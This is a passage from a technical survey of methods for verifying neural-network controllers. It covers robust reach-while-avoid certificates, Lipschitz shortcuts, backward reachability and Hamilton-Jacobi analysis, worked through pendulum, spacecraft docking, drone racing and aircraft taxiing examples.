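The third condition does not cover states with V above β, so the controller may fail there. The guarantee therefore holds on the set of states with V at most β, called a *level set*, which is usually larger than the initial set.

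For the pendulum with the feedback u = −0.2θ − 0.0125ω, one can write down a certificate without any training. Near upright, each step multiplies the norm ‖·‖_P from the discussion of contraction by 0.894, so let V(x) = ‖x‖_P. On the initial set, V is largest when the angle and velocity are both 0.3, which gives β = 1.54. On the unsafe set, it is smallest at an angle of 0.6 and zero velocity, which gives α = 2.76. Outside the goal square V is at least 0.18, and each step removes 10.6% of it, so ε = 0.019. (The difference between sin θ and θ is too small to change these figures noticeably.)

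Since V starts at 1.54 or below and is never negative, the pendulum must arrive within about 80 steps. It actually takes at most 20, because V falls much faster when it is large, and a single ε for all states describes only the slowest part of the descent.

### Training and checking certificates for docking

A neural policy rarely has such a convenient formula, so Mandal and colleagues trained V as well. In their version of the docking task, the deputy starts at rest inside a square around the chief. It must obey the original benchmark's speed limit and go no more than 1 m beyond the starting square. The certificate network has two hidden layers of 30 units.

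Reinforcement learning produces an initial policy, and a loop then alternates between training and checking:

1. The program adjusts the policy and the certificate together until neither the starting condition nor the fall condition fails on any sampled state.
2. The solver Marabou searches all states, including those between the samples, for a violation.
3. If it finds a counterexample, the program adds nearby states to the training data and returns to the first step.

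The loop ends when Marabou proves that there is no counterexample, or after 12 hours. In the first step, the penalty for a sampled state x with next state x′ is

$$\max\big(0,\; \varepsilon + \text{margin} + V(x') - V(x)\big),$$

averaged over the samples outside the goal with V at most β. During training, V has to fall by 0.0001 per step, but the solver demands only ε = 10⁻⁷. This leaves some slack for states between the samples. Changing the policy along with the certificate also helps, since no certificate can rescue a policy that sometimes steers the deputy away from the chief for good.

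The solver's query contains one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, one for the state before the step and one for the state after it. A direct proof of docking would need a copy of the policy for every step, and most of the docking policies the researchers trained took about 50 steps or more on average.

Even so, the plain method produced a certificate in only one of five attempts on the smallest task, after eight rounds and three hours. *Filtering* improved on this. A short piece of code in front of the network checks whether a state is in the goal or unsafe set and, if so, returns a fixed value. With β = 1, this value is −10 for the goal and 1.2 for unsafe states. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically. The condition on steps into the goal also becomes easy to satisfy because the goal's value is always low, whereas an untrained network might assign it high values.

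Larger starting squares were handled by *composition*, a chain of policies that each have their own certificate. The last policy brings the deputy from nearby to the chief. Each earlier policy starts further out and only has to bring the deputy into the level set of the next policy's certificate. The deputy is still moving when it arrives, so the intermediate goal has to include moving states, as the level set does. The last policy's starting square contains only states at rest.

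| Starting positions | Plain | Filtered | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 1 m on each axis | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not run |
| within 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not run |
| within 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| within 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| within 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| within 11 m | not run | not run | 5 of 5 |

The certificate for 11 m has five stages and took 5.7 hours. This figure somewhat understates the time needed, because it counts only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. The last column counts successes only for the final stage, while the first stage, the filtered certificate for 3 m, failed in three of five attempts. Still, composition clearly works in cases where a single certificate fails.

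All these certificates assume that the model is exact. Their values are guaranteed to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, so they guarantee almost nothing under disturbances. For example, if a certificate's Lipschitz constant were 2, a shift in position of 50 nanometres (5 × 10⁻⁸ m) could cancel the guaranteed fall.

### The robust condition

Wang and colleagues keep the conditions on initial and unsafe states and strengthen the third one. V must now fall by at least ε wherever a shift of size δ can put the next state:

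$$V(x) - V(y) \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x\notin X_G \text{ with } V(x)\le\beta \text{ and every } y \in B_\delta\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big).$$

This implies robustness in the sense of Definition 4.1. Take any initial state and any sequence of shifts of size at most δ. As long as the trajectory has not reached the goal before step t, it satisfies

$$V(x_t) \le \beta - t\,\varepsilon .$$

For t = 0, the inequality is the condition on initial states. If it holds at step t and x_t is not in the goal, then V(x_t) is at most β, so the robust condition applies to x_t. For any shift, the next state lies in the ball around f(x_t, π(x_t)), so V falls by at least ε and the inequality also holds at step t + 1.

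This inequality implies both arrival and avoidance. V is never below c, so the inequality can hold only while t ≤ (β − c)/ε, and the trajectory must reach the goal within that many steps. Up to and including arrival, V is at most β. Unsafe states have V ≥ α > β, so the trajectory has not met any. Setting δ = 0 gives the proof for the plain certificate.

Before arrival, all perturbed trajectories stay in the level set V ≤ β, so the proof does not need to track how far apart they are. This fixed set over-approximates the reachable set at every step, and the checker tests it instead of computing reachable sets step by step. With the thrusters off, repeated shifts of 0.0172 could put the deputy 3.6 m off course after 20 seconds, which is more than the distance from the chief to the edge of the safe square. With the controller on, the deputy responds to each shift before the next one arrives,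 and the robust condition includes this response at every step.

The drawback is that the condition must hold throughout the level set, including at states that no trajectory from the initial set can reach. A robust controller may violate the condition at such a state, and certifying it then requires a different V. A failed search for a certificate therefore does not show that the controller lacks robustness. Some theorems establish when certificates must exist. For example, *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems* (2024) proves that, for a class of disturbed systems, safety over a finite time implies that a time-dependent barrier certificate exists. But such a theorem does not guarantee that a small network can represent the certificate or that training will find it.

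The robust condition also puts an easily checked limit on the disturbance radius δ. If an undisturbed step from x moves the state by δ or less, the ball around the next state contains x. V(x) would then have to be less than itself, so no certificate exists. A disturbance that large can undo every step and hold the system at x forever. For docking, Wang and colleagues certify a radius of 0.0172 for one of their policies. From rest, one second of thrust F on one axis changes the velocity by F/12, so this policy must apply more than 0.2 N on at least one axis at every starting position outside the goal.

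Certificates can also be composed under the robust condition. If every certificate in a chain is robust, each policy brings the deputy to the next certificate's level set despite the shifts, and the chain tolerates shifts up to the smallest radius among its stages. Wang and colleagues do not use composition, and for docking they certify only starting positions within 1 m of the chief on each axis.

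### The Lipschitz shortcut

The robust condition involves two states, x and y, which makes the solver's work harder. If V is known to be fairly flat, however, one can check the plain condition and add a margin. Suppose that V has Lipschitz constant L and falls by at least ε_r at every undisturbed step. For any y within δ of the undisturbed next state x′,

$$V(y) \le V(x') + L\delta \le V(x) - \varepsilon_r + L\delta .$$

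V therefore falls by at least ε_r − Lδ under the disturbance, and this is positive whenever

$$\delta < \frac{\varepsilon_r}{L}.$$

Equation (19) in the appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper has V(y) ≤ V(x′) − Lδ in place of the first inequality. The minus sign must be a misprint, because setting y = x′ would make V(x′) smaller than itself, and the rest of the argument needs a plus.

The radius depends only on the ratio ε_r/L. Multiplying V by 10 multiplies both ε_r and L by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged, so a large decrease margin alone is not evidence of robustness.

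For the hand-made pendulum certificate, a shift of δ in both coordinates changes V by at most 5.12δ, so the shortcut gives a radius of 0.019/5.12, or about 0.0037. The controller tolerates larger shifts. Shifts of 0.001 cause a velocity error of at most about 0.034 rad/s, so with shifts of up to 0.0058 the error stays below 0.2 rad/s. The angle error is smaller, so the pendulum still ends up inside the goal square. Even in this simple case, the certified radius is at most about two thirds of the true tolerance.

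For neural certificates, the gap between the shortcut and a direct check is much wider. Wang and colleagues trained some of their certificates with a cap on the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. They bounded that constant by the product of the layers' *spectral norms*, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Their disturbances are measured in the maximum norm, so the bound must also be multiplied by the square root of the number of state variables. They then used Marabou to search for the largest δ at which the robust condition holds.

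| | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Fall required in training, ε_r | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Cap in the Euclidean norm | 3 | 1 |
| L in the maximum norm | 3√2 ≈ 4.24 | 1 × √4 = 2 |
| Radius from the shortcut, ε_r/L | 0.0012 | 0.005 |
| Radius from the solver | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |

The solver's radius is about seven times the shortcut's for the pendulum and more than three times for docking. Over five repeated runs, the solver's radius averaged 0.0072 for the pendulum and 0.0163 for docking, so the gap does not come from one unusually good network.

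The shortcut loses accuracy in several places. The product of spectral norms is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is unlikely in a trained network. The factor √2 or √4 is accurate only if V is steepest along a diagonal of the box. Even a correct L measures the steepest slope anywhere, while the smallest fall may occur somewhere flat. The solver instead compares the actual fall at each state with the actual values nearby.

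The solver's result shows roughly how much the shortcut loses. Suppose that V falls by exactly 0.005 in the undisturbed step from some state of the pendulum. Since the solver certified a radius of 0.0084, V must rise by less than 0.005 from the undisturbed next state to any point within that radius. The average slope of V from the next state to a point at the full radius is therefore below 0.6, while the shortcut assumes a slope of 4.24.

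The shortcut gives a poor estimate of how much disturbance a controller can take, but it remains useful because it needs no second search and shows what to change during training. A program can lower L or raise ε_r directly, whereas the solver returns a single number at the end.

### From the theorem to the program

The proof is short and correct, but a program that applies it has to deal with some matters that the theorem leaves aside.

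The guaranteed arrival time can be very long. The earlier figure of 11 million steps comes from a fall of 10⁻⁶ per step and a lower bound c of −10, the value at the goal. A tighter bound is possible because only the network's values outside the goal matter before arrival. If these are never below zero, arrival takes at most about a million steps, or 12 days for docking and 14 hours for the pendulum. The paper does not report the network's lowest value, but one more solver query would bound it.

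A smaller disturbance leaves a larger fall in V at each step, so the guaranteed arrival is earlier. For the docking certificate with L = 2, again assuming that V is between 0 and 1 before arrival, the shortcut guarantees arrival within about 1/(0.01 − 2δ) steps. This is 100 steps without disturbance, 200 for δ = 0.0025 and 1,000 for δ = 0.0045, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 0.005. Because the largest certified radius has the weakest time guarantee, it is better to fix ε first and then look for the largest δ when a deadline matters.

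Filtering causes a different problem, because it makes V discontinuous at the borders of the goal and unsafe sets. V has no finite Lipschitz constant on a ball that crosses one of these borders, so the Lipschitz theorem does not apply there. Suppose the undisturbed next state is just inside the docking goal, 0.345 m from the chief along x. V is −10 there, which easily satisfies the plain condition. A shift of 0.01 m puts the deputy outside the goal, where V is whatever the network returns. That value could be above β, which would break the guarantee.

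At the unsafe border, the error is more dangerous because the check can miss a violation. A deputy whose undisturbed next speed is 0.495 m/s along x is within the limit of 0.5 m/s, but a shift of 0.01 m/s can push it over. The network may be smooth and low on both sides of the limit, so its Lipschitz constant does not reveal the violation. Only the overwritten value of 1.2 marks the shifted state as unsafe.

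One can repair the shortcut by shrinking the goal set and enlarging the unsafe set, each by δ, before checking the plain condition. If the undisturbed next state is in the shrunken goal, every shifted state is in the original goal. If the undisturbed next state is outside the enlarged unsafe set, no shifted state is unsafe. In all other cases, the Lipschitz bound applies to the network itself, which is continuous.

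The radii from the solver do not depend on the Lipschitz theorem, as long as the solver's query includes the overwritten values. In Mandal and colleagues' query, every step that starts outside the goal must either lower V by ε or reach the goal, and the next state must be safe in both cases. The robust version applies the same conditions to every point in the ball. A deputy that arrives in the goal square too fast is in both the goal set and the unsafe set under Wang and colleagues' definitions. It counts as a failure here because the next state must be safe even when it is in the goal.

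The shifted states must also stay where the conditions have been checked. In the docking task, the state space is unbounded and the deputy enters the unsafe set whenever it leaves the safe box. The pendulum, however, can leave its state space without entering the unsafe set. Under the hand-made controller, a pendulum that starts at 0.3 rad and −0.3 rad/s reaches about −0.71 rad/s after three steps, even without disturbances. This is outside the permitted range of ±0.7 rad/s, and the pendulum has not yet reached the goal.

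Leaving the square does no harm in this example, because the norm keeps shrinking outside it too. A neural certificate does not guarantee this. The network returns a number for any input, so V may appear to fall as the state leaves the square, even though nobody has checked what happens at the next step. The robust condition should therefore also require every ball to lie inside the state space. Wang and colleagues define V only on that space, but they do not describe checking that the shifted states stay in it.

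Marabou handles only piecewise-linear functions, so it cannot represent the sine in the pendulum's equation exactly. Wang and colleagues use a tool called OVERT to enclose the sine between piecewise-linear functions, and the solver considers every next state that the enclosure allows. The proof remains valid, but for a somewhat smaller radius. With three pieces between 0 and 0.7 rad, the enclosure has a gap of at least about 0.002, which corresponds to 0.0015 rad/s in the next velocity. The paper also gives an error tolerance of 10⁻⁵, which three pieces cannot achieve, so the tolerance presumably refers to something else. The docking equations are linear in the state and the thrust, so they need no enclosure.

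### Forerunners and the claim to be first

*Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) had already used a certificate that holds for a whole family of systems. It works in continuous time with uncertain parameters, such as a mass known only to lie in some range. The rate of change of the certificate V must be at most −λV, with λ > 0, for several parameter values at once. The equations are linear in the parameters apart from a constant term, so a control input that satisfies the inequality at each of these values also satisfies it at every weighted average of them. A bounded shift of the state is a special case in which the parameter values are the corners of the box, four for the pendulum and 16 for docking.

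The same control input has to work for all these values, which their definition leaves unclear. In the system ẋ = pu, where p is 1 or −1, each value of p has some u that brings x closer to zero, but no single u works for both. Their theorem is correct on this point because it allows only inputs that satisfy all the inequalities together. Their training also penalises states where no such input exists.

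Their condition is often too strict for persistent shifts. It requires V to keep falling until the system reaches a single goal point, but a shift can push the system off that point as soon as it arrives. In the docking task, no controller can hold the deputy exactly at the origin while shifts keep moving it. Wang and colleagues require V to fall only outside a goal set, so their condition can still hold when shifts move the system within that set.

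The larger difference is in the proof, because Dawson and colleagues train on random samples and do not check the states in between. Their plots show small regions where the condition fails, and they argue that sparse violations cause only temporary overshoots. This argument may be reasonable for a fixed parameter error, but it is less convincing against an opponent, who can steer the system into such a region and try to keep it there. They acknowledge that good simulation results do not replace rigorous verification.

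Wang and colleagues say that they study "for the first time" how to synthesise neural certificates that provably satisfy the robust condition under bounded perturbations. This is true at most in a narrow sense. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, published similar work a month earlier, and the two papers share an author, Haoze Wu. They certify teams of robots and lines of vehicles whose dynamics are themselves neural networks fitted to data. They strengthen the fall condition by

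$$\tfrac12\,T\,(L_V L_x + L_{\dot V})\,M \;+\; L_V\,\hat\epsilon$$

and pass the result to a neural-network verifier in a loop like that of Mandal and colleagues. The first term covers what happens between time steps of length T. L_x and L_V̇ are the Lipschitz constants of the motion and of the rate of change of V, and M is the largest speed of the state. The second term is the Lipschitz shortcut again, with the model error ε̂ in place of δ.

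A certificate that meets this condition tolerates any error in the dynamics up to ε̂, including one that changes over time. Zhou and colleagues use separate functions for reaching and avoiding and require the system to converge to a point inside the goal, while Wang and colleagues use one function and have the solver check the whole ball. Zhou and colleagues also measure ε̂ only on a grid of states, and the model may be less accurate between grid points. If the error can change by as much as the state does and the grid spacing is 0.1, the true error could exceed ε̂ by 0.05. Their guarantee depends on accounting for this possible excess, for instance by adding it to ε̂.

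Other recent work focuses on the computation that checking requires, which limits the size of the networks. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, avoid exact solvers by dividing the state space into small pieces and using linear functions to bound the barrier function, its slope and the dynamics from above and below on each piece. If the bounds do not settle whether the condition holds on a piece, they subdivide it. This lets them verify larger networks than exact solvers can, but they prove only avoidance, and their model has no disturbance. Widening the bounds on the dynamics would presumably account for a bounded disturbance.

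The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an advantage of certificates that they do not require dividing up the state space. The certificate itself is a single function and needs no such division, but the method of Vertovec and colleagues divides the state space to check it, and the number of pieces can again grow quickly with the number of state variables.

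## Worst-case value functions: the disturbance as an opponent

When a search for a certificate fails, the cause may be the controller or the search itself. For small systems, one can settle this by computing exactly which starting states the controller succeeds from when an opponent picks the worst disturbance at every step. The computation starts at the goal and works backwards.

### The backward recursion

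Let W(0) be the goal set, and let F(x) again be the undisturbed step of the closed loop. For k = 0, 1, 2, … let

$$W(k+1) = W(k)\,\cup\,\{x \notin X_U : B_\delta(F(x)) \subseteq W(k)\}.$$

A state joins the set if it is safe and every next state the opponent can choose is already in the set. W(k) therefore contains exactly the states from which every perturbed trajectory reaches the goal safely within k steps. If a safe state is missing from W(k+1), the opponent has a shift that leads outside W(k), then one that leads outside W(k−1), and so on. The recursion can therefore also prove that the controller can fail from a given state, which an over-approximation usually cannot do.

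For example, suppose the closed loop halves the state and the opponent then adds a shift of at most δ. The goal is the interval from −1 to 1, and states above 3 are unsafe. With δ = 0.1, the next state is certain to be in the goal if x/2 lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so W(1) runs from −1.8 to 1.8. For W(2), x/2 must lie between −1.7 and 1.7, which would allow x from −3.4 to 3.4, but excluding the unsafe states leaves only −3.4 to 3.

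| δ | W(1) | W(2) | W(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.8 to 1.8 | −3.4 to 3 | −6.6 to 3 |
| 0.4 | −1.2 to 1.2 | −1.6 to 1.6 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| 0.6 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

With δ = 0.6, no state outside the goal ever joins the set, and the opponent can hold the system at 1.2 forever because 1.2/2 + 0.6 = 1.2. The threshold is δ = 0.5. Just below it, the set still grows, but very slowly at first.

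The recursion goes back to *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971). They look for a controller that brings the state into a target set at a fixed final time while an adversary, "Nature", chooses the disturbances. Each backward step first shrinks the next target to the points from which no disturbance can push the state out of the original target, then collects the states from which some control input leads into the shrunken target. To keep the state in a *target tube*, a permitted set for every time, each step also intersects the result with the permitted set for that time. They prove that starting inside the resulting set is necessary and sufficient for success. For a fixed learned policy, each step collects only the states from which the policy's own output leads into the shrunken target.

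Their sets can become empty because their final time is fixed. In the example with δ = 0.6, the states certain to be in the goal after one step run from −0.8 to 0.8, and those certain to be there after two steps run from −0.4 to 0.4. No state is certain to be there after three steps. Even a start at zero fails, since three shifts of +0.6 take the system to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05.

Later papers use the same scheme. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) writes each step as shrinking a set, stepping it back and intersecting. *Exploiting symmetry for discrete-time reachability computations* (2018) replaces the sets with *value functions*, which give the cost of each state when the controller and the disturbance both play optimally. If only leaving the tube has a positive cost, the controller succeeds from exactly the states with value zero.

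### Continuous time

Without discrete steps, the value function has to satisfy a differential equation. Let l(x) be positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it, such as the distance to its boundary with a sign. Let V(x, t) be the smallest l that the system meets between time t and the end of the run, t_end, when the controller tries to keep this number high and the opponent tries to make it low. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the equation for V, known as the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs* equation:

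$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d),\;\; l(x)-V\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,t_{\text{end}}) = l(x).$$

Here f gives the velocity of the state. The expression with max and min is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, when the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. The term l(x) − V keeps V from exceeding l(x), because a system that is unsafe now has already failed. The disturbance can force a failure from exactly the states with V ≤ 0. If the policy is fixed, the maximum over u disappears and only the minimum over the disturbance remains.

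When the task is to reach a goal, the controller and the opponent swap roles. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) also distinguishes *reachable sets*, for reaching a target at exactly the end time, from *reachable tubes*, for reaching it at any time up to then. The fixed final time of Bertsekas and Rhodes and the recursion for W(k) differ in the same way. A reach-while-avoid task needs a tube for the goal and must account for the unsafe set at the same time.

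### The worst-case arrival time is a certificate

Let N(x) be the smallest k for which x is in W(k), or infinity if there is none. This is the worst-case arrival time. Suppose that it is at most K for every initial state, and set

$$V(x) = \min\{N(x),\,K+1\}, \qquad \beta = K,\quad \alpha = K+1,\quad \varepsilon = 1 .$$

V meets all the conditions of a robust certificate. It is never negative, and it is at most K on the initial set. As long as the goal and unsafe sets do not overlap, no W(k) contains an unsafe state, so V is K + 1 on the unsafe set. If a state outside the goal has N(x) = k ≤ K, then every next state the opponent can choose is in W(k−1), so V falls by at least 1.

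Conversely, if a robust certificate has lower bound c, every trajectory arrives within (β − c)/ε steps, so the worst-case arrival time N has a common bound over the initial set. A robust certificate therefore exists exactly when there is such a bound.

The same argument gives N(x) ≤ (V(x) − c)/ε for every certificate V and every x in its level set, so every certificate, once rescaled, is an upper bound on the worst-case arrival time. The bound may be very loose. Even without disturbances, the hand-made pendulum certificate gave a bound of 80 steps for a trip of at most 20. This looseness helps when training a neural certificate, because N jumps at the border of each W(k) and a continuous network cannot reproduce these jumps.

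### Arrival without a common bound

The earlier example without a common deadline had an unbounded initial set. A one-dimensional system from Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, shows that a bounded one can cause the same problem:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.01\,x_t + 0.01\,(u_t + d_t), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\quad |d_t| \le 0.5 .$$

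The target is x < −1, and x must stay above −2. The best control input is −1 and the worst disturbance is 0.5, so the state follows x′ = 1.01x − 0.005 until it reaches the target. If it starts at 0.5, it stays there. If it starts below 0.5, its distance from 0.5 grows by 1% per step, and it reaches the target once that distance exceeds 1.5. This takes 111 steps from 0, 273 from 0.4, 735 from 0.499 and 1,430 from 0.499999. If the initial set contains every state from 0 up to but not including 0.5, every trajectory reaches the target, but no single bound on the number of steps covers them all, so there is no certificate. A bound of 273 steps does hold if the initial set ends at 0.4.

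The trouble here is that the initial set lacks its endpoint. A goal that is not open can have the same effect. Suppose the point 0.5 also belongs to the goal and the initial set runs from 0 to 0.5 inclusive. A system that starts at 0.5 is already in the goal, but one that starts just below 0.5 can still take arbitrarily long to get there. The same happens with a discontinuous controller that sends the system straight into the goal from exactly 0.5 and behaves as before everywhere else.

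As noted in the discussion of deadlines, if every trajectory reaches the goal, then all of them do so within some common number of steps, provided that the closed loop is continuous, the initial and disturbance sets are compact (closed and bounded) and the goal is open. Suppose there were no such bound. Then for every k, some initial state and sequence of shifts would keep the system out of the goal through step k. Let A_k be the set of all such combinations. It is closed because each state depends continuously on the initial state and the shifts, and because the complement of an open goal is closed. Each A_k contains the next, and all of them lie in one compact set, so they have a member in common. That member gives a trajectory that never reaches the goal, which contradicts the assumption that every trajectory does.

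For the pendulum and docking tasks, a robust certificate therefore exists if, despite the shifts, a ReLU policy always brings the state into the interior of the goal without passing through an unsafe state.

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, asks when a controller can keep a system in a region forever. His controller has the role that the opponent has here, since the opponent tries to keep the system outside the goal forever. Bertsekas gives examples in which a controller can keep the system in the region for any finite number of steps but not forever, and proves that this cannot happen under a compactness condition.

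A different type of certificate works without a common bound. *Controlled Reach-avoid Set Computation for Discrete-time Polynomial Systems via Convex Optimization* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) credits it to a 2022 paper by Zhao, Zhang, Wang and Xue. It requires a bounded function v to grow by a fixed factor λ > 1 at each step outside the goal, rather than fall by a fixed amount, and to be zero or negative on unsafe states. A positive v cannot keep growing without exceeding its bound, so the system reaches the goal from any start where v is positive. The function λ to the power −N(x) meets these conditions, apart from the continuity that Wu and colleagues also require. It is positive wherever N is finite, so a single function covers every start below 0.5. But it is tiny for starts with long arrival times, which causes trouble for neural networks.

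### The cost of a grid

Except for special systems, the sets W(k) have no simple formula, so programs compute the value function on a grid of states. With 100 points per coordinate, the pendulum needs 10,000 points and the docking task 100 million. Two drones with six state variables each would need 10²⁴. Lin and colleagues solve a three-dimensional problem with about a million points in at most two seconds on a graphics card. At that speed, the computation for the two drones would take about 60 billion years.

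Bertsekas and Rhodes show that for linear systems with polyhedral targets and control limits, all the sets remain polyhedra, so one can store them without a grid. For nonlinear systems, one option is to compute sets only near a planned trajectory. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, do this for reach-avoid tasks and bound the error of linearising the dynamics. From every state in each set, some control input leads into the next set despite the disturbance. They then train a network to steer towards the centre of the next set. Suitable inputs are proven to exist, but the network has only a statistical guarantee. Proving that the network works too would require checking that it sends every state of each set into the next set, shrunk to allow for the disturbance.

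### Learning the value function

Li and colleagues train networks to approximate the value function of a reach-avoid game. Let r(x) be positive exactly in the target and c(x) positive exactly in the safe states. Their value function satisfies

$$V(x) = \max_u \min_d \min\big\{c(x),\; \max\{r(x),\; \gamma\,V(f(x,u,d))\}\big\},$$

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A positive value requires that the state is safe now and either is in the target or can move to a state with positive value whatever the disturbance. Earlier methods for such games aimed at the equation with γ = 1, which can have several solutions, some with the wrong sign. With γ below 1, repeated updates converge to the only solution. If γ is also smaller than 1 divided by the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the value function is Lipschitz continuous, which seems to make it easier to learn.

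Discounting can make late arrivals hard to distinguish from failures, as the one-dimensional example shows. From x = 0, the value is about 0.12 for γ = 0.99 but only about 0.0004 for γ = 0.95, because the system arrives so late. From x = 0.5, where the opponent can hold the system forever, the value is exactly zero. When γ = 0.95, a network error of 0.001 is therefore larger than the difference between the two values. Li and colleagues likewise find that a small γ makes the learned set too small, while a large γ can destabilise training. They use 0.95 in their experiments, which have much shorter horizons.

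Training alternates between three networks: one chooses the control input, one chooses the disturbance, and one estimates the value. Because training may stop at a poor solution, the learned set of states with positive value is not guaranteed to be correct. Li and colleagues therefore add a separate check, which has two variants.

Both variants simulate the learned policy without disturbances and record its control inputs. They then check whether those inputs would still succeed from any start within ε_x of the simulated one and under any allowed disturbance. The *Lipschitz* variant uses the growth recurrence to bound the distance from the simulated trajectory, with ε_x as the initial distance and the largest effect of the disturbance on the next state in place of δ. It then lowers r and c at each step by the most they could change within that distance. If the lowered r is positive at some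 step and the lowered c is positive at every step up to then, all starts within ε_x pass.

The other variant uses *second-order cone programming*, a form of convex optimisation. It encloses the dynamics between linear functions and searches the resulting set of trajectories for the state that comes closest to violating each requirement. It can be less pessimistic than the first variant but takes longer. The computation required by both variants grows polynomially with the number of state variables, and both ran about ten times per second in the experiments.

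### Drone racing

In the main experiment, a drone has to overtake another on the way to a gate. The 12 state variables are each drone's position and velocity along three axes. The learned controller can accelerate its drone by up to 1 m/s² on each axis. The other drone flies towards the gate, and its acceleration may differ from the expected value by up to 0.1 m/s². At equal height the drones must stay about 45 cm apart, and the required distance is larger when the other drone is higher, because of the airflow below its propellers. The second test is a simulated highway task with three vehicles and 10 state variables.

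| Share of starts that succeed in simulation | Drone racing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| start in the learned set | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| start in the set certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

The simulations use random disturbances, which are milder than those an opponent would choose. Even so, the drone fails from 11% of the starting states with a positive learned value. Before certification, a positive value is therefore only an estimate that the task is possible from that state, and the policy trained with it may still fail there.

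If the model and the disturbance bound are right, certification shows that certain control inputs bring every start in the ball safely to the target within the checked horizon, which is 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the highway. It does not show that the learned value function is correct, because that function only helps choose which states to check and is not used in the proof.

The proof also holds only if the recorded inputs are applied. The feedback policy reacts to the disturbed state and may choose different inputs. A policy trained with another method failed from 3.3% of the certified drone starts, although a successful input sequence exists for each. The learned policy's 100% is therefore an experimental result and doesn't follow from the proof.

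Fixed inputs also limit the method to short manoeuvres. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, an unexpected acceleration of 0.1 m/s² moves the other drone by 11 cm in 15 steps, which a plan can allow for. After 150 steps, the drone would have moved by 11 m. A controller that reacts to the disturbance could handle this much better, but the certification doesn't take reactions into account.

Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 starts in the certified set, and the drone overtook successfully from all of them. They excluded a few crashes caused by low batteries or motion-capture failures, without saying how many. The proof's model includes neither cause, so these crashes do not contradict it, but they do count toward the drone's overall crash rate.

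*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), a dissertation, applies learned value functions to more complex robots, though only for avoiding obstacles. Derajić trains networks to predict how much less safe a state is than its distance from the obstacles suggests, for example because the robot is moving too fast to stop. The program subtracts this prediction from the distance. Because the prediction is never negative, the predicted safe set never includes a state inside a known obstacle, however large the network's error. The set may still include a state from which a crash is unavoidable, so Derajić calls the learned functions barrier "candidates". Most of his methods get their training data from a grid solver, which restricts them to small models, but one uses a search over extreme control inputs instead and handles up to 13 state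 variables.

### Checking a fixed controller with RoVer-CoRe

Lin and colleagues apply the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation to controllers that act on an inaccurate estimate of the state. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, treats the estimation error as a second disturbance. The policy is fixed, so only the opponent makes choices, selecting both the estimation error and any physical disturbance. The method checks that the system avoids the unsafe set, but not that it reaches a goal.

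If the policy is simple, the program can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, it uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the control inputs the network could produce for any allowed error. It then lets the opponent pick any input in that range, which is sound but pessimistic.

In one case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its offset and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from the network's errors on simulated images. If the bounds cover 99.68% of these errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds, up to the accuracy of the grid. If they cover 99.7%, the original controller fails, though other settings of its two gains succeed.

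These percentages apply to single images. If the camera took ten images per second and their errors were independent, a 20-second run would have a roughly even chance of at least one error outside the 99.68% bounds. Such an error would not necessarily cause a failure, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

In another case study, a rover drives among obstacles at 1 m/s with its headlights off, and its position error may grow by 0.1 m per second on each axis. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, yet they missed many states from which RoVer-CoRe found a collision. A stable estimate from random runs is therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

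Another experiment compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a set-propagation tool. Both tools had to find all states from which a rover with a neural controller could hit a round obstacle of radius 1 m. The controller's position estimate could be off by up to 0.5 m on each axis, and its heading estimate by up to 0.1 rad.

| Time covered | Volume, RoVer-CoRe (m²·rad) | Volume, NNV 2.0 (m²·rad) | Ratio |
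|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

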